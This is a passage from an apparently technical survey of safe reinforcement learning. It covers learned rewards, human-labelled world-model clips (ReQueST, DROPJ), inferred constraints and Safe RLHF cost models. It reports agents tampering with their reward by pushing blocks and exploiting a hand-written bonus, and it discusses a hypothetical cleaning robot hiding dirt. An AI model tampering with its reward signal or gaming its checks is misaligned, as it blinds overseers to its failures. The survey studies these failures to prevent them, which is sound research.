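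How long the reward stays corrupted depends on which block the agent pushes. The environment repositions one block at every step, so pushing it corrupts the reward only briefly. The other block stays where the agent leaves it, so every reward is wrong until the episode ends.

The standard agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible. This set its reward permanently to the maximum, so eating an apple no longer affected the reward. More training could not correct this, because the agent had corrupted the only signal that could have revealed its failure.

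Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. A network computes the agent's reward from predicted images, so moving the blocks doesn't raise the reward, and the contractors' sketches give the agent a reason to avoid the blocks. The agent still touched the blocks more often than the other agent fell off the cliff, especially in the small arenas, where the blocks stand between the agent and the apples.

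The comparison shows the benefit of a reward that doesn't pass through something the agent can move. It is weaker evidence about whether people can detect tampering, because contractors were instructed to draw the minimum whenever the agent got close to a red block, so they didn't have to work out what the blocks were for.

### A hack that the queries missed

The ReQueST agent also hacked its reward, through a part that Rahtz and colleagues had written by hand. The sketches rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one indefinitely. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. Some agents repeatedly triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

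Two rounds of feedback did not reveal this because the generated queries used clips chosen to maximise the learned reward, whereas the planner maximised that reward plus the bonus. A search for exploits has to use the reward that the agent will pursue, including any later additions.

Rahtz and colleagues also had trouble judging a reward model before using it. Its error on held-out sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the sketched clips didn't cover the states the agent went on to visit. They ended up choosing the model's settings by running agents in the arena that stood in for the real world, as Reddy and colleagues did with λ, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real task. In principle, a developer could run such trials inside the world model instead, but Rahtz and colleagues' world model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode.

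### Comparing clips instead of scoring them

Drawing a consistent curve is difficult and labelling every step is tedious, so people often find it easier to say which of two clips they prefer. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) combines such comparisons with a world model in a method called MoP-RL. Its planner simulates many action sequences, keeps the best ones, generates variations of them and repeats. The early sequences are poor and the later ones good, so planning produces a varied set of clips as a by-product. MoP-RL then selects the pairs whose comparison would be most informative about the reward.

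In a simple maze, MoP-RL used 1,000 runs in the environment to train its world model, then reached a 100% success rate after 30 more. PEBBLE, which has no world model, used 150 runs for initial exploration and needed another 200 to reach the same rate, so its total was 350 runs against MoP-RL's 1,030. Both used 60 comparisons. MoP-RL needs fewer runs overall only when several users share the world model or the task is hard. In an image-based version of the maze, PEBBLE had still not succeeded after 8,300 runs, while MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time after 2,800, or 69% with ten demonstrations.

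Liu and colleagues describe MoP-RL as safer than earlier methods, but they didn't count unsafe events, and the agent acts in the real environment while it is still learning. A program that never made mistakes supplied all the preferences and skipped pairs that were too close to rank. The experiments therefore don't show how well people would judge the same pairs.

### Playing inside the world model

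*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons with human labellers. In its method, DROPJ, a person rather than an optimiser produces the behaviour to be judged. The person plays the game inside the world model, using the same keys as in the real game, and deliberately drives into danger as well as driving well.

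DROPJ was tested in Car Racing. The world model learned from 600 recorded episodes of human play, which were mostly safe but included some deliberate mistakes. A person then drove ten imagined episodes of about 30 seconds each. DROPJ cut these into clips of 20 steps and showed the person random pairs. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe. If both were, the person also said which was better or called them equal. The agent then planned its driving with the reward model learned from 500 such answers.

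This saved a lot of waiting. On their computer, ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to synthesise one clip, and its best model needed 75 clips. The person had to wait while it synthesised them, because each new batch depended on the answers to the last.

| Method | Making clips | Labelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 242 min | 102 min | 344 min |
| Played clips, labelled good, neutral or unsafe | 5 min | 61 min | 66 min |
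| DROPJ | 5 min | 66 min | 71 min |

A faster computer would shorten the wait, but Kazantzidis and colleagues expect more complex environments to lengthen it. Asking about safety added only about half a second per query. A DROPJ query took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 for a plain comparison that also allowed ties.

### How a safety reason changes the label

The answers become a number μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of preferring the first clip that the reward model should learn to predict. Let Δ be the total predicted reward of the first clip minus that of the second. The model's predicted probability is

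p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when p equals μ, which happens when Δ = ln(μ / (1 − μ)). The label therefore sets how far apart the two clips' rewards should be.

| Answer | μ | Best value of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | as large as possible |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
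| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are safe and the second is better | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 | as low as possible |

With plain comparisons, every preference gets a label of 1 or 0, so a preference for faster driving counts as much as a preference for staying off the grass. DROPJ keeps the label of 1 for safety preferences and lowers it to 0.75 for the others. Once a faster clip's predicted reward is 1.10 above a slower one's, widening the gap further increases the loss, but widening the gap between a safe clip and an unsafe one always decreases it. The designer can change both values, which are called justification weights.

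Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety answers have more influence on a model while its predictions are still uncertain. At p = 0.5, the influence is 0.5 for a safety answer and 0.25 for an ordinary one. This doesn't guarantee that the finished model ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one, so the support for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

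### What the comparisons showed

To isolate the effect of playing, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared ReQueST with a version that used clips a person made by playing but kept ReQueST's three labels. The played clips gave a higher return (p = 0.06, one-sided test) but did not change the time spent on the grass. This is weak evidence that a person invents better clips than the optimiser, and the case that playing saves time is stronger.

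Adding the safety question had a clearer effect. The DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons, whether the person could call two clips equal (p = 0.02) or not (p = 0.004). It slowed down for turns, where the others often kept going and ran onto the grass or spun out. Its return was also lower, and the difference was significant against the version that allowed ties (p = 0.006). Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using plain comparisons for racing and DROPJ for driving in a city centre.

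These tests compared the best model from each method over ten episodes, which is very few for ruling out a rare failure. Kazantzidis and colleagues also picked the best models by return and time on the grass in the test environment, so this selection has the same problem as Rahtz and colleagues' tuning.

DROPJ also had an advantage over the methods with three labels. Those methods gave 10 points for a new patch of road and −1 for a step on the grass, copying the reward used for scoring. Kazantzidis and colleagues write that these methods have no direct mechanism for safety during deployment, but a designer could have made the penalty for grass larger. Without a comparison against methods with a larger penalty, it is unclear how much of DROPJ's advantage came from its form of feedback and how much from the weight it gave to safety. The comparison with plain preferences doesn't have this problem.

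The weights became harder to set when there were several hazards. Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars to the track, and the person now named the most serious hazard in each pair. With potholes but no other cars, lowering the weight for potholes from 1 to 0.95 made the car hit more potholes but almost never leave the road. Lowering the weight for grass instead had the opposite effect. Such small changes matter because a label of 0.95 limits the best reward gap to 2.9, while a label of 1 sets no limit.

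When other cars were also present, softening the ordinary preferences no longer clearly improved safety. The car had fewer collisions but spent more time on the grass and hit more potholes. Lowering the weight for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. A designer who tunes the weight for one hazard therefore has to check all the others again.

### Where DROPJ broke

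Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of labelling errors by deliberately changing answers. When they changed 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ's return fell somewhat and its time on the grass stayed near the minimum, while results from plain comparisons got much worse. The softened labels limit the damage because a wrong answer about speed can move a label only between 0.25 and 0.75.

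Errors about safety did far more harm. DROPJ was somewhat robust when up to 10% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong, but its performance collapsed beyond 15%. A wrong answer here gives the full label to the unsafe clip, so the reward model learns to raise that clip's reward relative to the other clip's.

A second person labelled the same 600 pairs. The two people disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs (about 2%) where at least one clip was unsafe and both answered, and on 22 of the 97 (about 23%) where both clips were safe. A model trained on the second person's answers also kept the car off the grass, and its return wasn't significantly different. Ordinary disagreement between labellers was therefore well below the level at which DROPJ collapsed.

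The 2% disagreement rate leaves out the pairs hardest to judge. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, and one skipped another 38, so more than a third didn't get two answers. Some skips followed from the labelling rules, but others were due to artefacts in the world model's images or to ambiguous driving. If people tend to skip pairs that show a particular hazard, the reward model learns little about it, and the disagreement rate stays low.

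Unlike the errors in the test, human errors also aren't spread at random. The second person labelled most borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, and the car trained with those labels drove closer to the edge. A habit like this shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe in one direction, and correct labels nearby don't cancel out the shift.

DROPJ was surprisingly robust to a poor world model. With 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the model could barely depict a turn, but the car still drove fairly well and mostly stayed off the grass. With only ten episodes, the car could hardly drive.

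The car's performance fell sharply when the road and the grass both changed colour, but not when only one did. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger, so either colour alone was enough to guide the car. People had labelled the clips correctly, but the model had still learned a rule about colour instead of one about roads. More accurate labels wouldn't fix this unless the clips also varied in colour.

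### Reducing the human labour

Some work in 2026 relies less on people for labelling. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for robots that learn in a world model, trains a separate model of safety costs using an automatic collision check. *UniIntervene++* (2026) extends the approach of Saunders and colleagues to physical robots. A learned agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as backup.

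Automatic labelling avoids the fatigue and inconsistency of human labellers, but it covers only hazards that someone has already defined and can measure. A collision check, for example, would detect a robot knocking over a glass but not a cleaning robot hiding dirt under a rug.

DROPJ also tried using models to check the labeller. It trained an ensemble of reward models on answers known to be correct and flagged new answers that differed from the ensemble's prediction. In a preliminary test, this caught obvious slips. Rahtz and colleagues similarly reviewed the sketches that a small reward model fitted worst, and corrected them until they found no more problems. Both methods find answers that are inconsistent with the rest, so they would miss a mistake that the labeller makes every time.

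### Whether people recognise an unsafe state

The methods here that use human labels all depend on people recognising danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it held up well for cliffs, red blocks and grass. In each case the hazard was visible, and the labellers had either been told about it beforehand or defined it themselves. The experiments show that people can apply a known rule to imagined clips with few errors, but they don't test whether people would notice a hazard nobody had thought of.

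Poor images make even known hazards harder to recognise. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to sketch a reward of 0 when a clip was too blurred to follow. This is sensible, but 0 is well above the minimum that marks danger. If the world model blurs whatever it has rarely seen, unfamiliar hazards will tend to get a neutral label, which will not lead the planner to avoid them.

Hidden hazards are a more serious difficulty because even a clear picture doesn't reveal them. Suppose the blocks in the tampering experiment were grey boxes whose purpose nobody had explained. A contractor who saw the agent brush past a box on its way to an apple would draw a rising curve. A second contractor would probably do the same, so the two would agree almost perfectly while both rewarded tampering.

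Rahtz and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for tasks of current practical interest, but possibly too strong for future systems that might tamper in ways people can't recognise. For those systems, they look to methods that help people judge behaviour they couldn't evaluate unaided. The problem may arise sooner, because a labeller who doesn't know how the reward reaches the agent could miss tampering involving the grey boxes, even by a simple agent. None of these experiments tested this directly by planting a hazard without telling the labellers and counting how many marked it.

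## Experiments with learned constraints

Constraint inference learns from demonstrations, which can reveal hazards that a labeller would not recognise. If experienced staff always walk around an unmarked grey box when stepping over it would be quicker, there is probably a reason not to step over it. The method searches for the rule that would explain why people passed up reward, and stores it in a constraint model.

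### A penalty that adjusts itself

In a constrained Markov decision process, let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost, and d the limit on that cost, or budget. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The usual method introduces a number λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ that minimises,

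J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, raising it if the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it if the cost is below the limit.

Section 1's cleaning robot earned 4 points for each dump behind the sofa, and the classifier gave each dump a probability of only 0.2. With a fixed penalty weight of 10, the robot lost 2 points per dump and kept dumping. If the designer instead sets a budget of 0.5 and starts λ at 10, the robot dumps all day at first and its cost goes far over budget. λ then rises until it reaches 20, where the penalty for a dump is 4 points and cancels the reward. If each dump earned 8 points, λ would rise to 40.

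A constraint can therefore hold where a fixed penalty is too small to outweigh the reward, because the penalty keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the constraint's limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that the problem has no duality gap, which means that at the right multiplier the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. A fixed penalty slightly above 20 would also have stopped the dumping, but with a constraint the designer doesn't have to guess that value.

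Raising λ doesn't help if the cost model assigns a hazard zero cost, since λ times zero is zero. The budget also limits only the average cost. A robot that dumps five times on half of its days and never on the others has an average cost of 0.5, which is within budget. A budget of zero rules this out, but then even slight false alarms about genuine pick-ups raise λ until the robot stands still, as it did under the oversized penalty in Section 1.

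### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known environment, a known reward and a set of demonstrations, and ask which constraint would make the demonstrations most probable. They assume that demonstrators usually, but not always, choose well. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory τ with return R(τ) is then

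P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories.

A constraint C removes every trajectory that breaks it, which shrinks the sum to Z(C). For N independent demonstrations D, none of which breaks C, the probability becomes

P(D | C) = exp(R(τ₁)) · … · exp(R(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N

If any demonstration violates C, the demonstrations have zero probability under C. The rewards and demonstrations are fixed, so only Z(C) varies with the choice of constraint. The best constraint therefore removes the trajectories that people would most probably have taken without it, but none that they did take. If all constraints were equally plausible beforehand, it is also the most probable constraint given the demonstrations.

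Suppose staff can steer a delivery cart across a building through the laboratory, the north corridor or the south corridor. These routes have returns of 3, 2 and 2, and the staff always take the north corridor. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, the probability of that choice with no constraint is 7.4 / (20.1 + 7.4 + 7.4), or 0.21.

| Rule | Laboratory | North corridor | South corridor |
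|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Laboratory forbidden | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory and south corridor forbidden | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Forbidding the laboratory is a sensible inference, because it raises the probability of ten trips in a row along the north corridor from about 2 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000. Forbidding the south corridor as well raises the probability to 1, so maximum likelihood always favours adding this second rule. It does so even after three trips, when the evidence for the rule is weak, because staff who were free to use either corridor would choose north all three times in one case out of eight. If it keeps adding rules this way, the method eventually forbids everything that nobody demonstrated.

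Scobee and Sastry limit this overfitting by adding one constraint at a time, each on a single state, action or feature. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and demonstrated behaviour by less than a set threshold. In the cart example, forbidding the laboratory reduces the divergence from 1.55 to 0.69, and forbidding the south corridor as well reduces it to 0. Both rules would pass the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments.

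The divergence also depends only on the proportions of trips, so it is the same for three trips as for 300 in the same proportions. Scobee and Sastry chose it because the raw probability of the data shrinks with every added demonstration. But the stopping rule doesn't account for the number of demonstrations, so the designer has to make sure there are enough. In their simulated grid world, the share of spurious constraints fell as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the data closely while many of its constraints were wrong.

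With 100 demonstrations on the nine-by-nine grid, the method found real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The start was in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. Demonstrations can't reveal a rule that never conflicts with the current reward. If the goal moved to the upper left, the ban would matter, but the constraint model wouldn't include it.

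Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from earlier walks across the same space when it was empty, so they did not have to guess it. The method detected the obstacle and made walking through it unlikely, but it missed some blocked squares and wrongly marked three free ones as blocked. It also requires every demonstration to obey the rule, because it can never forbid anything that appears in even one demonstration.

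### When the known reward is wrong

Because the method takes the reward as given, it attributes any gap between the reward and people's behaviour to a constraint. This can correct a misspecified reward. The cleaning robot's proxy reward gives 20 points for repeatedly dumping dirt and 8 for honest cleaning. If those are the only two options, the probability that a person dumps dirt is 0.999994 under the model. A few demonstrations of ordinary cleaning are therefore enough to infer a constraint against dumping, without the robot ever having to dump dirt. This evidence gets stronger the more the proxy overrates a hack.

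The correction can be wrong in a new task because the algorithm learns what people avoid but not why. Suppose staff are allowed to enter the laboratory but avoid it because the cart disturbs people working there. The designer's reward omits this disturbance, so it gives the laboratory route a return of 3 when the true return is −2. The algorithm forbids the laboratory, and in normal use the cart behaves correctly. If a flood then lowers the return of each corridor to −6, staff would cut through the laboratory, but the cart still isn't allowed to.

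The same error can also make the constraint too permissive. If the laboratory's occupants move to another room, the ban still covers the old floor area, and the cart disturbs them in the new room. A constraint on the feature "people are working here" would have applied in the new room too, but only if the designer had included that feature.

Liu and colleagues explain in the survey that many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations, and that most methods assume a known reward to make the answer unique. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not make this assumption. Demonstrators with different aims help identify the constraints, because a place they all avoid is more likely to be forbidden than merely unrewarding.

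### What the early benchmark found

Counting every possible trajectory is feasible on a small grid but not for a walking robot. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended maximum-likelihood inference to continuous states and actions. Methods of this type alternate between training a policy under the current constraint and updating the constraint to forbid what the policy does but the experts don't. The training searches for rewarding behaviour that the constraint still allows, much as ReQueST's J₊ queries do, but the label comes from the behaviour's absence from the expert demonstrations instead of a person's judgement.

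Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four such methods. Nobody knows the exact rules that human drivers follow, so the researchers imposed their own constraints, trained expert agents with access to them, and used those agents as demonstrators. Five tasks limited a simulated robot's position. Two involved driving through 3,041 scenarios built from recordings of real motorway traffic, with a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres to other cars.

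GACL adds a learned penalty directly to the reward. The other three methods enforce the learned constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. BC2L trains a classifier to distinguish expert behaviour from the policy's, MECL uses maximum likelihood, and VICRL learns a distribution over possible constraints. The benchmark's violation rate is the percentage of test runs in which the policy broke the true constraint.

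| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway, distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method was best throughout. GACL broke the motorway rules least often, but its average reward was −19.3 with the speed limit and −17.0 with the distance limit, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that adding penalties directly to the reward can make driving much worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because GACL also learns its constraint differently.

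Liu and colleagues also mixed violations into the half-cheetah demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories contained one. The learned policies broke the constraint more often as the share rose. GACL and BC2L were affected most, while MECL was the most robust until the share reached 80%. These methods can tolerate some imperfect demonstrations, unlike Scobee and Sastry's original algorithm, but as of 2022 they were far from reliable even when the demonstrations contained no violations.

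### Whether a separate constraint is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a reward from demonstrations. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) found that a simplified constraint inference method based on this technique matched or outperformed earlier methods on a set of continuous-control tasks.

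The project page *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* explains that the two problems are equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions. The policy in a constrained problem maximises r − λc. Since λ and c appear only as a product, an algorithm can learn that product as a single correction to the reward. This removes one of three nested optimisations and a common source of unstable training.

The result weakens the case for learning a separate constraint when the aim is to reproduce safe behaviour in the same task, but one could still matter if the reward changes. A learned correction of slightly more than 4 points stops the cleaning robot from dumping when a dump earns 4 points, but not when it earns 8. A cost model with a budget can be reused in the new task, where training would find a new penalty weight. A benchmark that trains and tests on the same reward can't detect this difference.

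### Learning a constraint without unsafe data

Most of these methods need to see unsafe behaviour as well as safe behaviour. Some let the policy break the rule while it explores. ICSDICE, the main method that learns from a fixed dataset, needs recordings of policies that may have broken it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace these recordings with imagined behaviour. Their method, CF-KKT, works in four steps:

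1. It learns a world model from safe expert demonstrations.
2. It takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, randomly perturbs the actions in 64 ways and simulates the results.
3. It keeps the variations with a higher predicted return than the expert's, including an estimate of the reward still to come.
4. It trains a network to mark those variations as unsafe and the demonstrations as safe.

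If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, a variation with a higher return must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. In practice, neither condition fully holds. Zhang and colleagues checked the kept variations against the true constraints, and in every task at least 92% contained a violation.

The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe what must be true at the best solution of a constrained problem. If a small change to the expert's trajectory would raise the reward, some constraint must rule out that change, which helps to place the boundary. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the imagined variations alone, it ranked safe and unsafe states well but rejected everything outside the demonstrations. With the KKT conditions alone, it was too permissive in four of the five tasks. Using both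 brought the share of accepted behaviour closest to the true share on average.

CF-KKT was tested on five simulated robots with ten random seeds each. It learned its constraints from about 50,000 steps of expert behaviour, while ICSDICE also received 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. The violation counts below are averages per 1,000 steps. For the last column, CF-KKT used a neural network's approximation of the reward.

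| Task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah, position limit | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

CF-KKT with the exact reward had fewer violations than ICSDICE in every task, although the half-cheetah and walker still broke their limits often. Another baseline had only 37.6 violations on the walker task, but it earned much less reward. In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT's map of the forbidden area overlapped with the true one by 71% on average, versus 43% for ICSDICE.

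With the learned reward, violations rose in all five tasks, and in two of them CF-KKT did worse than ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network can predict the reward accurately but still get its slope wrong. The slope is how the reward changes when the robot acts slightly differently, and the KKT conditions depend on it. Training the network to match the true slope reduced violations in every task, but this is possible only if the true reward is already known. Although the experiment tested approximation errors rather than a designer's mistaken idea of the task, it shows that constraint inference can be sensitive to errors that a check of predicted rewards would miss.

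CF-KKT learns the constraint "without unsafe data". For the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues then trained the final policies partly on the same suboptimal recordings that ICSDICE uses, to keep the comparison fair, after filtering out the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. The violation counts therefore don't show that the whole process, from demonstrations to a finished agent, works without such recordings.

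*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) addresses what an agent should do in unfamiliar states. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, includes a safety assessment in its estimates of future reward, so an agent in an uncertain state learns to move back towards safe ones.

### Constraints from ranked demonstrations

Demonstrations show what people avoid but not how bad the avoided outcomes would be. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), a person sorts trajectories into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Three groups of ten trajectories provide 300 pairwise comparisons without anyone having to judge each pair.

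Ordinary comparisons show which behavior is worse, but not by how much. In one simulated task, the penalty was 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one, but a comparison would show only that red is worse. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore also have the person specify the relative sizes of the gaps between groups, which play a similar role to DROPJ's justification weights. Their method recovered penalties of different severity more accurately than the earlier methods they tested.

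The method treats the true reward as a known part plus an unknown penalty, so the penalty can also compensate for mistakes in the known part. Someone has to supply the very bad trajectories, which is easy in a simulator. In principle, a person could also produce them inside a world model, as DROPJ's drivers did.

### The cost model in Safe RLHF

Developers of chat assistants commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's preferences between responses. A single preference has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

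The crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and it counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. These labels are necessary because rankings determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost leaves every ranking unchanged, but a limit needs a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues put it at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, the training loss is

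−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w C(w)) − log σ(s_l C(l))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), C is the predicted cost, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Suppose w is unsafe and l is safe. Costs of 3 and 1 rank them correctly but give a loss of 1.49, because the safe response has a positive cost. Costs of 1 and −1 have the same difference and a loss of 0.75.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. The change matters more here than it did for the cleaning robot, because safe responses have negative costs that can offset harmful ones. One response with a cost of 4 and nine with a cost of −1 average −0.5, so a model that responds harmfully one time in ten can satisfy a limit of zero. They added an adjustable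 safety margin to the limit, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to judging each response separately, and counts it as safe only if its cost is zero or less.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. In each round, the model generated responses, crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers retrained the reward and cost models and then the language model. From the second round, they also looked for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added these to the prompt set. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The adjustable multiplier balanced the two aims better than a fixed weighting.

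The crowdworkers judged the harmful text before any user could receive it, so the correction happened before deployment. This also avoids dangerous exploration, because a sampled response has no effect until someone acts on it. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the labelled data, reports that costs fell after Safe RLHF training. But a learned cost model assigned those costs, so any harmful response it failed to detect would count as safe. The human evaluation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the cost model.

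Later work mostly changes how training enforces the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a requirement that it do so with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. This can work, as any fixed penalty above 20 would have stopped the cleaning robot. But the designer then has to know how much reward a model can gain per unit of cost, including through hacks nobody has found yet.

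*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response. Developers can therefore adjust a finished model without retraining it, but the correction has to work on every response, as with a run-time filter. All these methods depend on what the cost model learned to recognise as harmful.

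### Choosing which constraint question to ask

Passive demonstrations can be slow to settle even a simple question. Suppose the laboratory in the cart example is known to be off limits, and a designer thinks the south corridor is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed. After three trips along the north corridor, the probability that the south corridor is forbidden is 8/9, or 0.89. A fourth trip raises it only to 0.94. If the designer instead closes the north corridor and asks for one more trip, the driver will either take the south corridor or turn back, which settles whether it is forbidden.

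An active method looks for such requests automatically. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents one for robots, called GP-ACL. It represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that includes an uncertainty estimate at each point. GP-ACL can learn constraints in continuous, high-dimensional spaces without demonstrations that violate them.

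Other methods already produce the uncertainty estimates this requires. VICRL learns a distribution over constraints, so a designer could ask about the places where that distribution is widest. Papadimitriou and Brown mention an earlier Bayesian method that allows active learning in the same way.

The designer could also use questions to test whether people avoid the laboratory because of a rule or because the designer's reward is wrong. In a simulator, the designer could make both corridors slower and slower and ask drivers to choose a route each time. Drivers who eventually cut through the laboratory are weighing its drawbacks against the delay, and those who never do are probably following a rule. GP-ACL was designed to find unknown constraints and leaves unknown rewards to other methods, so its questions can show where people won't go but not whether a mistake in the reward is the reason.

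## Experiments that repair an existing reward

Constraint inference assumes the designer's reward is correct and attributes any mismatch with human behaviour to a hidden rule. The methods in this section instead treat the reward itself as suspect. If most of the reward is right, correcting only its mistakes should take less human effort than learning a whole reward from scratch.

### A written reward as evidence

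A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may not reflect what the designer wants in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt paths. The reward favours reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, so if the robot later meets lava, it drives straight through.

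Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Let φ(ξ) count the features of a trajectory ξ, such as steps on grass, so that a reward is a list of weights w and a trajectory earns w·φ(ξ). IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write the weights w̃ if they lead to behaviour that is truly good in the training environment M:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

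Here w* is the true list of weights, φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows w̃ in M, and β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer can write either a reward that sends the robot around the grass or one that sends it across. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the detour is worth 3 whether or not grass is bad, while the crossing is worth 1 if grass is bad and 4 if it is harmless. At β = 1, the designer writes the grass-avoiding reward with probability 0.88 if grass is bad and 0.27 if it is harmless. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing that reward raises the probability that grass is bad from 0.5 to 0.77.

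The calculation leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before, because the training environment has none. Every possible lava weight is multiplied by a count of zero, so all of them explain the written reward equally well.

The robot also has to account for the uncertainty when it plans. If crossing the lava is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and going around is worth 4 either way, a robot that maximizes the average reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled possible true rewards and chose the trajectory with the best worst case, which here is going around. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it over the whole trajectory, probably because no single sample then had to give every terrain a low reward.

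"Inverse Reward Design" (IRD) tested its method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot using IRD entered the lava far less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but at test time one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The IRD robot could not tell which sensor's readings the designer had meant to reward, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

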